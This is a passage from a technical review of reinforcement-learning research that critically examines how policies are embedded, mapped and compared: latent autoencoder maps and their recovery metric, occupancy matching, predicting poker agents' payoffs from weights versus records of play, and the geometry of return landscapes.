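A recovery of 0.5 sounds like half a success, but on the standard task a car that never moves would get about that. It uses no fuel, so its return is 0. The worst policy pushes at full strength for all 999 steps without reaching the goal and gets −99.9, while a good one gets close to 100:

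(0 + 99.9) / (100 + 99.9) ≈ 0.5

When the smallest networks were reduced to one coordinate, recovery was 0.51 with a pool of 10,000 networks and 0.50 with a pool of 100,000, with almost no variation between repetitions. Tenedini and colleagues say that such maps failed to learn any meaningful encoding.

The gain from adding coordinates is also partly due to sampling more points. The researchers decoded 100 points when the latent space had one dimension, 2,500 when it had two and 4,913 when it had three. The highest of 2,500 returns will tend to beat the highest of 100 even if both maps are equally good.

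More importantly, recovery doesn't measure how many dimensions the behaviours have. It depends only on the best decoded policy for each task, so four good policies are enough for a perfect score on all four tasks. A one-dimensional curve can pass through any four points, however many dimensions the space around them has. The encoder could also give each original agent another agent's code without lowering recovery.

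A stricter test is to rebuild each policy and compare it with the original. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) compares their returns, and on HalfCheetah most rebuilt policies came within 10 per cent of the originals. The method represents a policy using the states and actions it produces, not its weights, and training includes an extra loss that arranges the latent space by return. A standard variational autoencoder, trained without that loss, mixed good and bad policies together in its latent space. Accurate reconstruction is evidently not enough to make skill vary smoothly across the latent space.

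### When the best agents in the data are weak

Many of the recoveries in the table are slightly above 1. Tenedini and colleagues suggest the autoencoder may have generalised, but acknowledge that chance variation in the returns may have contributed. The differences are tiny. On the standard task, a recovery of 1.02 is a gain of about 4 points on a scale of 200.

On harder tasks, recovery can exceed 1 by much more and still mean very little, because the denominator depends on how good the best random agent happens to be. Suppose the best agent in the data moves forward for 80 of 1,000 steps and the worst never does. A decoded agent that moves forward for 88 steps has a recovery of 1.1, yet it spends more than nine tenths of the episode not moving forward.

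Those numbers are close to the real ones for Hopper. Fraschini's master's thesis, *Advancing Behavioral Compression in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), plots the returns of 50,000 random Hopper policies. In one task, a policy earns a point for every step in which the robot moves forward faster than a set speed, up to 1,000 points. No random policy reached 100. The best scores for moving backward were even lower, and fewer than a dozen policies did well at either task.

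On Hopper's standard reward, the best random policies scored around 1,000. The robot gets a point for every step it stays upright, so it could score 1,000 by standing still for the whole episode. The policies that Faccio and colleagues trained on Hopper had an average return of nearly 3,000.

Tenedini and colleagues report good recovery on both Hopper and HalfCheetah, using 10,000 random networks in each pool and 5, 8 or 16 coordinates, but the intervals around their figures are wide. They did not report a search of the latent space for either robot. The random policies are so weak that even perfect recovery on Hopper's forward task would show only that the autoencoder had preserved the behaviour of a robot that hops briefly and then falls over or stops.

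Selecting policies by novelty may make a high recovery even easier to reach. The dataset in the formula contains only the selected policies, and Fraschini and colleagues found that selecting for unusual actions often discards the rare good policies. If the best policy in the pool is discarded before it reaches the autoencoder, its absence doesn't reduce the recovery.

### How small action errors compound

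The behavioural loss treats every sampled state as a separate test, but in an episode each action affects all the states that follow. Imagine a simple robot that is meant to stand still. Each action adds to its velocity, and the velocity adds to its position. The original policy always outputs 0, while the rebuilt one always outputs 0.01. The behavioural loss is 0.01² = 0.0001, which looks like a near-perfect copy. After 100 steps, though, the rebuilt robot's velocity is 1 and it has moved

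0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 50.5

units from where it started. If it had to keep its speed at or below 0.05 to earn a reward, as in one of the Hopper tasks, it would earn nothing after the fifth step.

Errors don't always grow like this. A policy that responds to the robot's velocity could correct the drift, and an error in a state the robot never reaches would have no effect. The action-matching loss is the same in all these cases if the errors are the same size.

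### Matching occupancy instead of actions

Fraschini and colleagues therefore compare policies by the states they visit. They keep the sequence of random networks, selection, autoencoder and search, but use this new measure of behaviour in both the selection and the loss.

Their selection favours policies that help the population as a whole to cover more states. If d_i is the occupancy of policy i and d̄ is the average occupancy of the population, the policy's score is

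ρᵢ = H(dᵢ) + D_KL(dᵢ ‖ d̄)

The entropy H is high when a policy spreads its time over many states, and the divergence D_KL is high when it visits states that the others don't. The average of H + D_KL over all policies is exactly the entropy of d̄, so each policy's sum is its contribution to the spread of the whole population.

For example, suppose policies A and B never leave room 1 of a three-room building, while C divides its time equally between rooms 2 and 3. The average occupancy is 2/3 for room 1 and 1/6 for each of the others. A and B have zero entropy and a divergence from the average of ln(3/2), so each scores 0.41. C has an entropy of ln 2 and a divergence of ln 3, and adding these gives a score of 1.79. The average of the three scores is 0.87, which is also the entropy of the average occupancy. A selection based on this score would keep C first, even if A and B took very different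 actions within room 1.

The new loss compares the average occupancy of a group of policies with that of their rebuilt versions:

L = D_KL(d̄_original ‖ d̄_rebuilt)

Running every rebuilt policy after each update of the autoencoder would take far too long, so Fraschini and colleagues record episodes of the original policies once and reweight them. For an episode with states sₜ and actions aₜ, the weight before scaling is

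w = Σ_θ̂ Πₜ π_θ̂(aₜ | sₜ) / Σ_θ Πₜ π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

The numerator sums over the rebuilt policies and the denominator sums over the originals. The weight measures how much more or less likely the rebuilt group is to produce this episode. The probability of an episode also depends on how the environment responds to each action, but those terms are the same in both sums and cancel out.

The formula multiplies probabilities over the whole episode, so small differences compound in the loss just as they do in the environment. If every policy in the rebuilt group gave each action in one 1,000-step episode a probability 1 per cent lower than the originals did, that episode's weight would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

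Matching only a group's average could let two agents swap places on the map, since the average would stay the same. Training on random groups of five makes this less likely, because a swap changes the average of any group that contains only one of the two agents. Fraschini and colleagues chose small groups for a related reason, to prevent the autoencoder from turning every code into the same average policy.

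They also admit that their estimate is biased, because they record the episodes with the random part of each policy switched off, to avoid erratic behaviour, but calculate the weights as if it had been on. Unlike action matching, their method has to run the policies before anyone has chosen a task. The loss alone needs 50,000 episodes, 20 for each of the 2,500 selected policies, so the method makes most sense when many tasks can share one map.

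### The ablation on Hopper

Fraschini and colleagues tried all four combinations on Hopper to separate the effects of the selection and the loss. They decoded a grid of points from each latent space, coloured the points by return, and compared the resulting maps by eye.

| Selection | Loss | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|
| By novelty of actions | Actions | Little structure, mostly low returns |
| By novelty of actions | Occupancy | Smoother, but few areas of high return |
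| By states visited | Actions | Some high returns, scattered erratically |
| By states visited | Occupancy | High returns in large, connected areas |

The selection seems to determine whether the map contains good policies, and the loss seems to determine whether those policies end up near each other. This result is sensible, but it is based on how maps from two random seeds look. Measuring how smoothly return varies would have strengthened it.

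The search results show the same pattern. On Mountain Car and Reacher, searching the occupancy-matched space gave final returns comparable to those from the action-matched space and from standard algorithms. On Hopper, search collapsed in the action-matched space but was competitive with standard algorithms in the occupancy-matched space.

Fraschini and colleagues also tried sampling a few dozen codes and starting the search from the best one. In Mountain Car, that code usually gave such a good policy that little searching was left to do. This suggests that the map is good, but it also shows that Mountain Car becomes easy with a varied set of policies to choose from.

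Even the improved method depends heavily on its starting data. Fraschini reports that the latent search did not beat the best policy in the training data on any of twelve tasks, and calls this limit a behavioural ceiling. When only a handful of policies out of 2,500 behave in some useful way, the autoencoder can reduce its loss more by reproducing the common behaviours, so it loses the rare ones. The later paper by Fraschini and colleagues reports one exception, Hopper's backward task, where the search found a policy better than any in the data. The best policy in that data was poor, which made it easier to beat.

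The thesis also reports only the best 10 of 15 runs, which makes its results look better. Even so, the latent search matched or beat every standard algorithm on only 6 of the 12 tasks.

### Why the two Hopper results disagree

Tenedini and colleagues reported good recovery on Hopper with action matching, but Fraschini and colleagues found that it fails there. The two teams are nearly the same people, and Tenedini shares first authorship of the second paper, so the results are unlikely to conflict because the second team misunderstood the original method. The experiments differed in several ways.

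| | Tenedini and colleagues | Fraschini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Coordinates | 5, 8 or 16 | 2 or 3 for maps; 3, 5 or 8 for search |
| Tasks | Forward, backward, standstill, jump | Forward, backward, standstill, standard reward |
| Evidence | Best of 10,000 decoded policies, relative to the data | Coloured maps and the progress of a search |

The maps may be poor because they use only two or three coordinates, fewer than Tenedini and colleagues ever used on Hopper. The number of coordinates doesn't explain the failed searches, though, because both studies used 5 and 8.

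The data may explain part of the difference. The second study started with five times as many networks but kept only 5 per cent of them, and good Hopper policies are extremely rare. If a pool contained a dozen good policies and novelty were unrelated to skill, selecting 5 per cent for novelty would keep fewer than one of them on average, so the autoencoder could have no good policies to learn from. Such a loss would not have shown up in the first study, because it would also have lowered the standard for a perfect recovery.

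The difference in measures probably matters most. Recovery needs only one good policy among 10,000 random draws. If one code in 5,000 gave a good policy, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

A search starts from a small region and moves towards higher returns, so if good codes are isolated and everything around them is equally bad, it has no direction to follow. On a map like the one in the ablation, where high returns are scattered, recovery would be high but a search would fail.

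The rules of the task may have differed too. Tenedini and colleagues describe Hopper episodes as lasting 1,000 steps, while in the second study episodes also ended when the robot fell. If the first version let episodes continue after a fall, a robot lying motionless would have earned nearly the maximum score for standing still.

So the two findings are probably compatible. Calculating the recovery on the second study's maps would test this directly, without new training.

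### The dimension of the states an agent can reach

There is some theory on how many dimensions an agent's experience has, but it concerns states, not policies. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, consider all the states that an agent can reach within a short time of some fixed state, as training changes its policy. They prove that these states concentrate near a manifold of dimension at most

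2d_a + 1

where d_a is the number of values in each action. The number of values in the state doesn't appear in the bound.

The proof approximates the agent's movement over a short time. Each component of the action pushes the state in some direction, which gives d_a dimensions. These pushes change as the state changes, which adds at most d_a more. The last dimension comes from how the system moves on its own. The approximation error grows with the cube of the elapsed time, so the bound holds only locally.

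The theorem also assumes an environment without randomness, exact information about how actions affect future reward, and a policy network with one extremely wide hidden layer. In the limit of infinite width, Tiwari and colleagues can treat the policy as linear in its weights, but not in the state.

Their experiments fit the bound under less ideal conditions. They trained DDPG agents on four simulated robots, collected the states the agents visited, and estimated the dimension of this set from the spacing of its points. Every estimate was below 2d_a + 1 and far below the number of state variables. They also built an artificial system with one action and between 3 and 10 state variables. A controller that can change its actions freely over time can drive this system to any state, but the states reached by 1,000 random neural policies had an estimated dimension of no more than 3, which is the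 bound for one action.

Hopper has three joints to control, so the formula gives 7, compared with 11 values in its state. This larger state may be another reason why action matching worked better on Mountain Car, where a grid over two variables covers the car's possible states quite well. Random points in an 11-dimensional box will mostly be combinations of height, angles and velocities that the robot never reaches, so the autoencoder mostly learns to copy actions that the robot will never need to take.

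But a limit on how many coordinates describe an agent's states does not limit how many describe its behaviour. In the corridor with ten cells, the agent's state has only two coordinates, position and speed, while its behaviour takes ten numbers to describe. Behaviour can also be simpler than the states. A leaf in a storm passes through a complicated set of states, but if it could only twitch slightly, its policies would all lead to much the same behaviour.

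The autoencoder experiments are still the best evidence that policies need few dimensions, and they did suggest that more complex environments need more coordinates. One or two were often enough in Mountain Car but gave poor maps of Reacher. Fraschini found that the latent search needed as many as eight in Reacher and Hopper to compete with the best standard algorithms. These numbers depend on the autoencoder, the selection and the search as well as on the behaviours. A more direct test would measure the distances between policies' recorded occupancies, estimate the dimension from those distances as Tiwari and colleagues did for states, and check whether the estimate stays the same as the networks grow.

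## Do the weights reveal an agent's strategy?

In a 2026 comparison on two small poker games, predictors given a policy network's weights did no better than guessing, while those given records of its play did much better. The weights do contain the strategy, because the network computes every action from them, but the encoders in that study failed to extract it. Researchers have more reliably used weights to determine how a network was trained.

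### Strategy and performance

Performance is how much reward an agent collects, and strategy is how it plays to get it. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated humanoid that can move forward by walking, hopping or dragging itself. They define the two properties separately:

f(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

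b(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ m(sₜ, aₜ)]

The quality f is the expected return, with later rewards counting for less. The behaviour descriptor b adds up other signals m, such as whether a foot is on the ground, in the same way. The researcher chooses which signals to measure, so a claim that a map sorts agents by strategy depends on that choice.

Grouping agents by their weights can give different results from grouping them by strategy. Uber's *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019) compares agents trained with six algorithms, four gradient-based and two evolutionary. In the gradient-trained networks, the first-layer weights often looked like edge detectors and were largest for the newest of the four video frames in each observation. In the evolved networks, these weights were less structured and not clearly larger for the newest frame.

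But in Seaquest, a submarine game, agents from one gradient-based algorithm, A2C, played like the evolved ones, going to the bottom of the sea and staying there until the oxygen ran out. Agents from the other three gradient-based algorithms learned more sophisticated strategies. Sorting the agents by their first-layer weights would therefore have put A2C in the wrong group.

### Two small poker games

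Kuhn poker has two players and three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player checks or bets another chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player checks or bets, and if they bet, the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The game has only 12 information states, each defined by the player's own card and the betting so far.

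The solution to Kuhn poker shows how different strategies can perform equally well. The first player may choose any number α from 0 to 1/3, then bet with probability α on a Jack and 3α on a King, and always check with a Queen. With α = 0 this player never opens with a bet, and with α = 1/3 the player opens with a bet in four hands out of nine. If the player also responds correctly to the opponent's bets, both versions lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against a perfect opponent.

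Aggression matters much more against a bad opponent. Suppose the second player acts at random and the first player bets or calls with probability b, whatever the card. The first player's average payoff is then

(b − (1 − b)²) / 2

which rises from −0.5 for a player who never bets or calls to 0.5 for one who always does. A test that asks for an agent's payoff against a random opponent is therefore partly a test of whether the embedding records aggression.

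Leduc poker is larger, with 936 information states. It has six cards, two of each rank, and a second round of betting after the players see a shared card. A pair wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

### Populations and encoders

*Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues at Brown University, compares several ways of embedding policies for these games, using three kinds of population.

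The first consists of untrained networks with random weights. The usual starting weights produced players that all behaved much like coin-flippers. Their average payoff against a random opponent was 0.124, close to the 0.125 that the formula above gives for b = ½. Wang and colleagues therefore drew the weights from a wider range, which raised the standard deviation of the payoffs from 0.022 to 0.258.

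The second population comes from policy space response oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that repeatedly trains a new agent to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. The third comes from neural population learning (NeuPL), which does the same with one shared network. An extra input selects which agent the network plays, so all the agents have the same weights and differ only in that input.

The main comparison used the random networks, each with three hidden layers of 256 units. One method used the raw weight vector without an encoder. A weight autoencoder was trained to compress the vector and reconstruct it. A functional encoder also took the weights as input, but it was trained on a behavioural loss computed from action probabilities in randomly chosen information states.

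The trajectory encoder never receives the weights. It takes a record of what an agent saw, did and won, and turns it into an embedding z. For two records i and j of the same agent, training reduces

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/t) ]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, t is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other records in the batch. The loss is low when an agent's two records have similar embeddings and other agents' records are far away. The two records come from games against different opponents, so the encoder has to find what stays the same in the agent's own play.

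Wang and colleagues also tested an older encoder by Grover and colleagues, which learns from records of play by imitating the agents and telling them apart. Finally, they tested the full table of action probabilities, which has one entry for each action in each information state. This is the fingerprint method with every state of the game as a probing state.

### What the encoders could predict

A linear predictor then estimated payoffs from each kind of embedding. The table gives the reduction in mean squared error relative to guessing the average payoff, so a negative number means the predictor did worse than that guess.

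| Embedding | Kuhn, random opponent | Leduc, random opponent | Kuhn, two agents | Leduc, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | −16.9% | −10.3% | −6.9% | −3.6% |
| Weight autoencoder | 0.0% | 0.0% | −10.0% | −5.1% |
| Functional encoder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Trajectory encoder | 71.1% | 27.8% | 47.2% | 8.6% |
| Grover encoder | 72.4% | 32.3% | 51.6% | 18.7% |
| Full table | 71.9% | 22.0% | 78.0% | Out of memory |

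None of the three methods that start from weights was useful. The trajectory encoder's reductions of 71 and 28 per cent correspond to correlations of at least 0.84 and 0.53 between predicted and actual payoffs. Predicting how much a perfect opponent would win from each agent was harder, and in Kuhn poker the raw weights gave nearly six times the error of a guess.

Payoff measures performance rather than strategy. The most direct evidence about strategy is a pair of plots of 1,000 random Kuhn poker players, coloured by how often they bet or raise. In the trajectory encoder's plot, aggressive players are at the top and passive ones at the bottom, while in the weight autoencoder's plot the two are mixed together.

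A record of play contains the bets themselves, so an encoder needs only to count them, which makes the trajectory plot less surprising. A classifier using trajectory embeddings assigned agents to the correct one of five aggression groups 80 per cent of the time in Kuhn poker and 56 per cent in Leduc, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Wang and colleagues don't report the same score for weights, so the negative result for weights rests on how one plot looks.

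Recognising an opponent was also easier than exploiting one. Given a record of play, a classifier using trajectory embeddings identified the right agent out of 500 in 48 per cent of cases in Kuhn and 58 per cent in Leduc. Using the embeddings to choose a counter-strategy from a library of 450 agents earned 0.935 per game in Leduc, hardly more than the 0.923 from always using the agent with the best average. A perfect choice would have earned 1.899.

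### How much the failure proves

A linear predictor had little chance of predicting payoffs from the raw weights in this test. It needs one coefficient for each of the network's more than 130,000 weights, and the study had only 1,000 random networks, half of them for training the encoders. With so many coefficients, a predictor can fit the payoffs of its training agents even if the weights are unrelated to payoffs, and then fail on new agents. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, had about 350 Cart-Pole networks for every weight.

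A few of those 130,000 numbers were probably informative. Wang and colleagues drew the biases of the output layer at random between −1 and 1. Kuhn poker has two of these biases, one for each action, and they shift every decision in the same direction. If the rest of the network contributed nothing, they could set the probability of betting anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent. A predictor given only these two biases might well have beaten the guess, but the study didn't test one.

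The zeros in the table look like a different kind of failure. In all three Kuhn runs against the random opponent, the error with the functional encoder equalled the error of the guess to four decimal places. In the two-agent task, the two errors differed by about 1 per cent or less. Embeddings that varied at random between agents would usually have made the predictions slightly worse, so the ties suggest that the encoder gave every agent almost the same embedding, which left the predictor with almost no information for telling them apart.

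The weight autoencoder is likely to perform poorly because random weights spread over almost all the available dimensions, with no simpler underlying structure. The best an autoencoder can do with them is output something close to the average network.

The functional encoder could in principle do better, since Tenedini and colleagues had some success with a similar loss on random networks. But they trained on 1,000 to 10,000 networks after selection, compared with 500 for Wang and colleagues, and judged the result by the best policies the decoder produced.

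The encoders were also simple. None accounted for the arbitrary order of the hidden units, and the predictors applied to their outputs were all linear. Wang and colleagues call their methods very basic and suggest that better network designs might make weight autoencoders more workable.

The size of the trajectory encoder's advantage is also uncertain because there were only three random seeds. Its error reduction ranged from 66 to 74 per cent in Kuhn, but from 19 to 41 per cent in Leduc. The full table's range in Leduc was 9 to 30 per cent, which overlaps with the encoder's, so there is only weak evidence that learned embeddings beat the full table there. The evidence that the trajectory encoder beat the weight-based methods is much stronger, since it did so in every run.

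### Why weights predicted scores elsewhere

Moulin and Elbers found correlations of up to 0.94 between predicted and actual scores when they gave a reader the weights of trained PPO agents. Training may leave a common trace in the weights that random networks lack, but this explanation is an untested inference.

The way Wang and colleagues drew their weights makes this plausible. They used orthogonal matrices multiplied by 2.2, and the squared weights of a 256-by-256 matrix of this kind always add up to

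2.2² × 256 ≈ 1,239

The hidden-layer weights therefore had the same overall size in every random network. The PPO agents' scores may have been predictable mainly because weights grow as an agent learns, but that signal could not exist in the poker population.

But the PSRO agents don't fit this explanation. They had been trained, and their weights still failed to predict their payoffs in Kuhn poker. Predictions from the raw weights had 218 per cent more error than a guess, and those from the weight autoencoder had 1 per cent more, while those from the trajectory encoder had 20 per cent less. Training is evidently not enough for these methods to predict an agent's payoff from its weights.

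The two results may still be compatible. The maze agents ranged from complete failures to good players, so a reader of the weights could do well by detecting how much each agent had learned. The PSRO agents had all trained to beat some opponent, and their payoffs against a random opponent varied much less than those of the random networks. They probably differ more in which opponents they trained against than in how far their training had progressed.

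The readers also differed. Moulin and Elbers used nonlinear networks, one of which took statistics of each layer as input, and nobody has tried those on the poker agents. Running both kinds of reader on both populations would show how much of the difference comes from the agents.

### What weights reveal about training

The evidence that weights record a network's training is much stronger. In 2020, Eilertsen and colleagues recovered most of the training settings of their image classifiers from the weights. They had discarded the networks that failed to learn, so they weren't just detecting whether training had succeeded. The choice of training images was clearest in the first layer, whose filters respond to edges, and the optimiser was clearest in the biases of the convolutional layers.

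Later work has extended this to other properties and larger networks. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes learned embeddings of network snapshots that can be used to predict accuracy, settings and how long training had run. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) uses weights to predict which earlier model a network descends from.

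Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate the mix of texts used to fine-tune a language model. They place 15 points on the path between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. At each point θ̃ they take a sample text, compute its gradient g, and measure

⟨−g, v⟩ / ‖v‖, where v = θ_after − θ̃

Each candidate text gets a score for how far training on it would push the weights in the direction they actually moved. Texts from a category that made up much of the training data should score higher. A small network then converts the scores into estimates of each category's share of that data. The average error per category was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, two older language models, compared with 0.154 for assuming equal shares. The method needs the starting weights and labelled samples of the candidate texts as well as the final network.

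Training history can reveal behaviour if the same training reliably produces the same behaviour. This was true of the networks that Clemens trained to imitate five simple machines, since identifying a network's training data also identified the machine it copied. Naive Bayes, a classifier that considers each weight separately, classified 99 per cent of these networks correctly. It probably relied on differences that each machine's data produced in individual weights, perhaps in their typical size. It can't have relied on what the networks compute, because that depends on how the weights combine.

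Reinforcement-learning agents trained with the same algorithm, game and settings may learn different strategies. Agents trained with different algorithms can also learn the same strategy, as happened in Seaquest.

### Describing agents by what they do

The alternative is to embed agents by their behaviour. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, by Li, Rozada and Ribeiro, does this for simulated robots. It defines a policy's embedding as an average

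h_π = E[f(s, a)]

over the states and actions that the policy produces, where f is a learned list of features. In practice the encoder receives 32 state–action pairs in no particular order and outputs 32 numbers. Li, Rozada and Ribeiro avoid raw weights because a reader of weights works only for policies that are neural networks, and usually only for a single architecture.

The dataset contains about 500 policies per environment. For the half-cheetah, these are snapshots taken throughout the training of PPO agents with different balances between running fast and saving energy. They include fast but wasteful runners, slow but economical ones, and policies from early in training. Each policy ran for 8,000 steps to provide the records.

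A linear predictor estimated the returns of unseen policies from these embeddings with a mean squared error of 0.201, on a scale where guessing the average would give an error of about 1. Without the part of the loss that arranges policies by return, the error was 0.850. The error on the training policies was only 0.029, so the predictor was much less accurate on new policies. The test may also have been fairly easy. For the half-cheetah, the training set contained every fifth snapshot, and if the unseen policies were the snapshots in between, they closely resembled policies in the training set.

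The returns measure speed and energy use separately, so these embeddings contain some information about an agent's style as well as its skill. Li, Rozada and Ribeiro ran 100 trials in which they searched the latent space for a policy with a given forward return and a limit on energy use. In 98 trials, they found a point that met both requirements according to the predictors. When they ran the resulting policies, the forward return missed its target by about 12 per cent on average.

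Leaving out the weights has two drawbacks. First, the decoder is a single network that imitates any agent in the population when given its embedding. It doesn't rebuild the agent's own network, so it can't be used to repair that network or find which weights produce a habit. Second, researchers have to run every agent, which removes the main practical advantage of reading weights. They may need only a modest amount of play, though. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, Wang and colleagues got almost the same accuracy after training their encoder on 10 records per agent as on 50.

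A record of play also covers only the situations that came up. In Kuhn poker, a player who goes first and bluffs a third of the time when holding a Jack will bluff in one hand in nine on average. There is a (8/9)¹⁰, or about 31 per cent, chance that ten hands will include no bluffs, making the record look like that of a player who never bluffs. After 50 hands the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. But if the opponent never bets, no number of hands will show how the player responds to a bet, even though the weights determine the response exactly.

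## What lies between and beyond the agents on the map?

A straight line through weight space between two snapshots of the same training run usually passes through other working agents, while a line between agents from separate runs usually passes through weights that fail. Generators can also produce weights for policies that score as well as trained ones, but a good score doesn't show that the policy is new.

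### Drawing a slice of the return landscape

The return landscape is the function R(θ) that gives the return of every weight vector θ. For the small Cart-Pole network it has 212 inputs, so researchers draw a slice of it instead. They start from a trained agent θ, choose two directions d₁ and d₂, and plot

R(θ + x·d₁ + y·d₂)

as a height above the point (x, y).

Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, drew such slices around PPO agents in 27 environments. They chose each direction at random and then rescaled it, unit by unit, to match the agent's own weights:

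dⱼ ← (dⱼ / ‖dⱼ‖) · ‖θⱼ‖

Here θⱼ holds the weights of unit j. Without this rescaling, the picture would depend on the arbitrary scale of each relu unit, because the same amount of noise has far less effect on a unit with large weights. The rescaling also sets the scale of the axes, so that at x = 1 and y = 0 the random change to each unit is as large as the unit's own weights. The Cart-Pole slice runs from −3 to 3. In simple control tasks like this one, the region of high return often fills the whole picture.

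Sullivan and colleagues set the range of each plot by hand to bring out interesting features, so a peak that looks narrow in one plot may be wider than one that looks broad in another. The plots also take a lot of computation. The Cart-Pole slice has 31 × 31 = 961 points, and each took at least 200,000 steps of play, for a total of at least 192 million steps.

A slice along two random directions leaves out almost all of weight space. In n dimensions, a random step of length 1 moves only about 1/√n along any particular direction, which is 0.07 for 212 weights and 0.004 for 70,000. If the return collapses along a single direction, a random slice will hardly show it.

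Slices also don't show where other agents are. Sullivan and colleagues trained 18 agents from different random seeds in each of four environments and found that the slices for any one environment looked very alike. But each slice is centred on its own agent, so the similar slices could come from 18 agents on the same peak or on 18 different peaks.

### Cliffs along the gradient

Sullivan and colleagues also looked along the policy gradient, the direction in which the expected return rises fastest, because training doesn't move in random directions. They estimated the gradient from a million steps of play and measured the return at 30 points along it. In many cases the return held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. These cliffs appeared occasionally in almost every environment, and some of the most extreme were in Cart-Pole, where the random slice shows a broad plateau.

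To check that cliffs affect training, they picked 12 snapshots that faced a cliff and 12 that didn't, and trained each for another 2,048 steps. With A2C, an older policy-gradient algorithm, the return fell on the cliff snapshots under all eight combinations of settings, by between 0.3 and 8.5 per cent. It rose on the other snapshots under seven of the eight. With PPO, the return never changed by more than 0.4 per cent in either group.

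Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO avoids the cliffs. But PPO also gained almost nothing where there was no cliff, so it may have moved too little to fall off one.

### Noisy neighbourhoods

A single update can ruin an agent. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied 600 policies for simulated robots, taken from three algorithms with 20 runs each and ten snapshots per run. They made 1,000 copies of each policy, gave every copy one update from a different batch of data, and ran it. Nothing about the robots, the policies or the starting state was random, so any difference in return came from the weights.

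Their measure of fragility is the left-tail probability,

LTP = P(0 ≤ Y < ½ · mode(Y))

where Y is the return after one update and the mode is its most common value. For some policies, up to about 10 per cent of updates cut the return to less than half its usual value. Policies with the same average return could differ widely in this respect. In Hopper, one policy hopped with a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed, while another with a similar return stayed upright and was very stable.

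The failing robots collected reward at almost the same rate as the successful ones until they made a sudden misstep and then fell or got stuck.

This limits what any map of weights can show. A smooth function of the weights must predict nearly the same return for two agents whose weights are nearly identical, even if one earns half as much as the other. Rahn and colleagues argue that the distribution of returns around a policy represents its performance better than the policy's own return does. A map coloured by the average return of each agent's neighbourhood would probably be easier to read, though it would take many more runs to make.

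Some neighbourhoods are less noisy than others, and training can steer towards them. Rahn and colleagues rejected updates that worsened the low end of the distribution, and after 40 updates the policies were less fragile than with ordinary training. Their method has to run many updated policies before it accepts each step. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) avoids this by training a critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, to predict the whole distribution of returns, and penalising policies for which this distribution has heavy tails.

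With this penalty, the standard deviation of the return after one update fell from 799 to 196 in Walker and from 234 to 58 in Hopper. In the half-cheetah it rose from 265 to 413. Jabs and colleagues expected little benefit there, because the ordinary critic already tracked the variation in returns fairly well, but they didn't predict that the penalty would do harm.

The training algorithm also affects how wide a neighbourhood is. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures width as the distance at which half of 64 randomly perturbed copies of a policy no longer solve the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies had neighbourhoods 2.2 to 5.7 times as wide as those of policies trained with PPO, depending on how width was defined. This is expected, because evolution strategies train by scoring many noisy copies of a policy, which favours weights whose neighbours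 also work.

### Straight lines between trained agents

Rahn and colleagues also mixed the weights of two policies directly:

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

Here the line runs directly between the weights of two policies, whereas Chang and colleagues followed lines through the latent space of their Cart-Pole map, where a decoder produces the weights at every point. When both policies came from the same run of TD3, a relative of DDPG, the return stayed high along the whole line, even though at least 100,000 updates separated them, but it collapsed partway when they came from different runs.

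A larger test used 500 pairs of each kind per environment and 100 points per line. Rahn and colleagues added a little noise at each point and counted how often the return fell below a tenth of the lower of the two original returns. This happened far less often for pairs from the same run.

The valleys may arise because each run specialises in one family of behaviours. They could also come from the arbitrary order of hidden units, which snapshots of one run share but separate runs don't. Repeating the test after aligning the units would help to separate the two explanations. If the valleys disappeared, the order of the units would be enough to explain them.

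*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that, in other kinds of networks, straight paths of low loss typically require either a shared early stage of training or a reordering of the units. It also distinguishes straight paths from curved ones, which may keep loss low where a straight path does not. A drop in performance on the straight path between two agents therefore doesn't prove that they belong to separate regions.

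Training can also create the connection. *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts PPO and A2C to train a continuous region of weight space at once, with an objective that requires every point in the region, including those between agents, to work as a policy. These policies react differently when the environment changes.

### Measuring the regret landscape

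More recent work replaces pictures of the landscape with a number. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study the regret

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

which is how far the policy with weights w falls short of the best possible return. Around a local minimum of the regret, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight vectors whose regret is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

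For example, suppose a policy has two weights. If G = w₁² + w₂², the good region is a disc of radius √ε with area πε, so λ is 1. If G = w₁², the second weight doesn't matter, so the good region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A lower λ means the weights can change more freely without doing harm, and Elliott and colleagues treat it as a measure of how simple the policy is. Two such harmless changes are rescaling a relu unit and changing weights that matter only in states the agent never visits.

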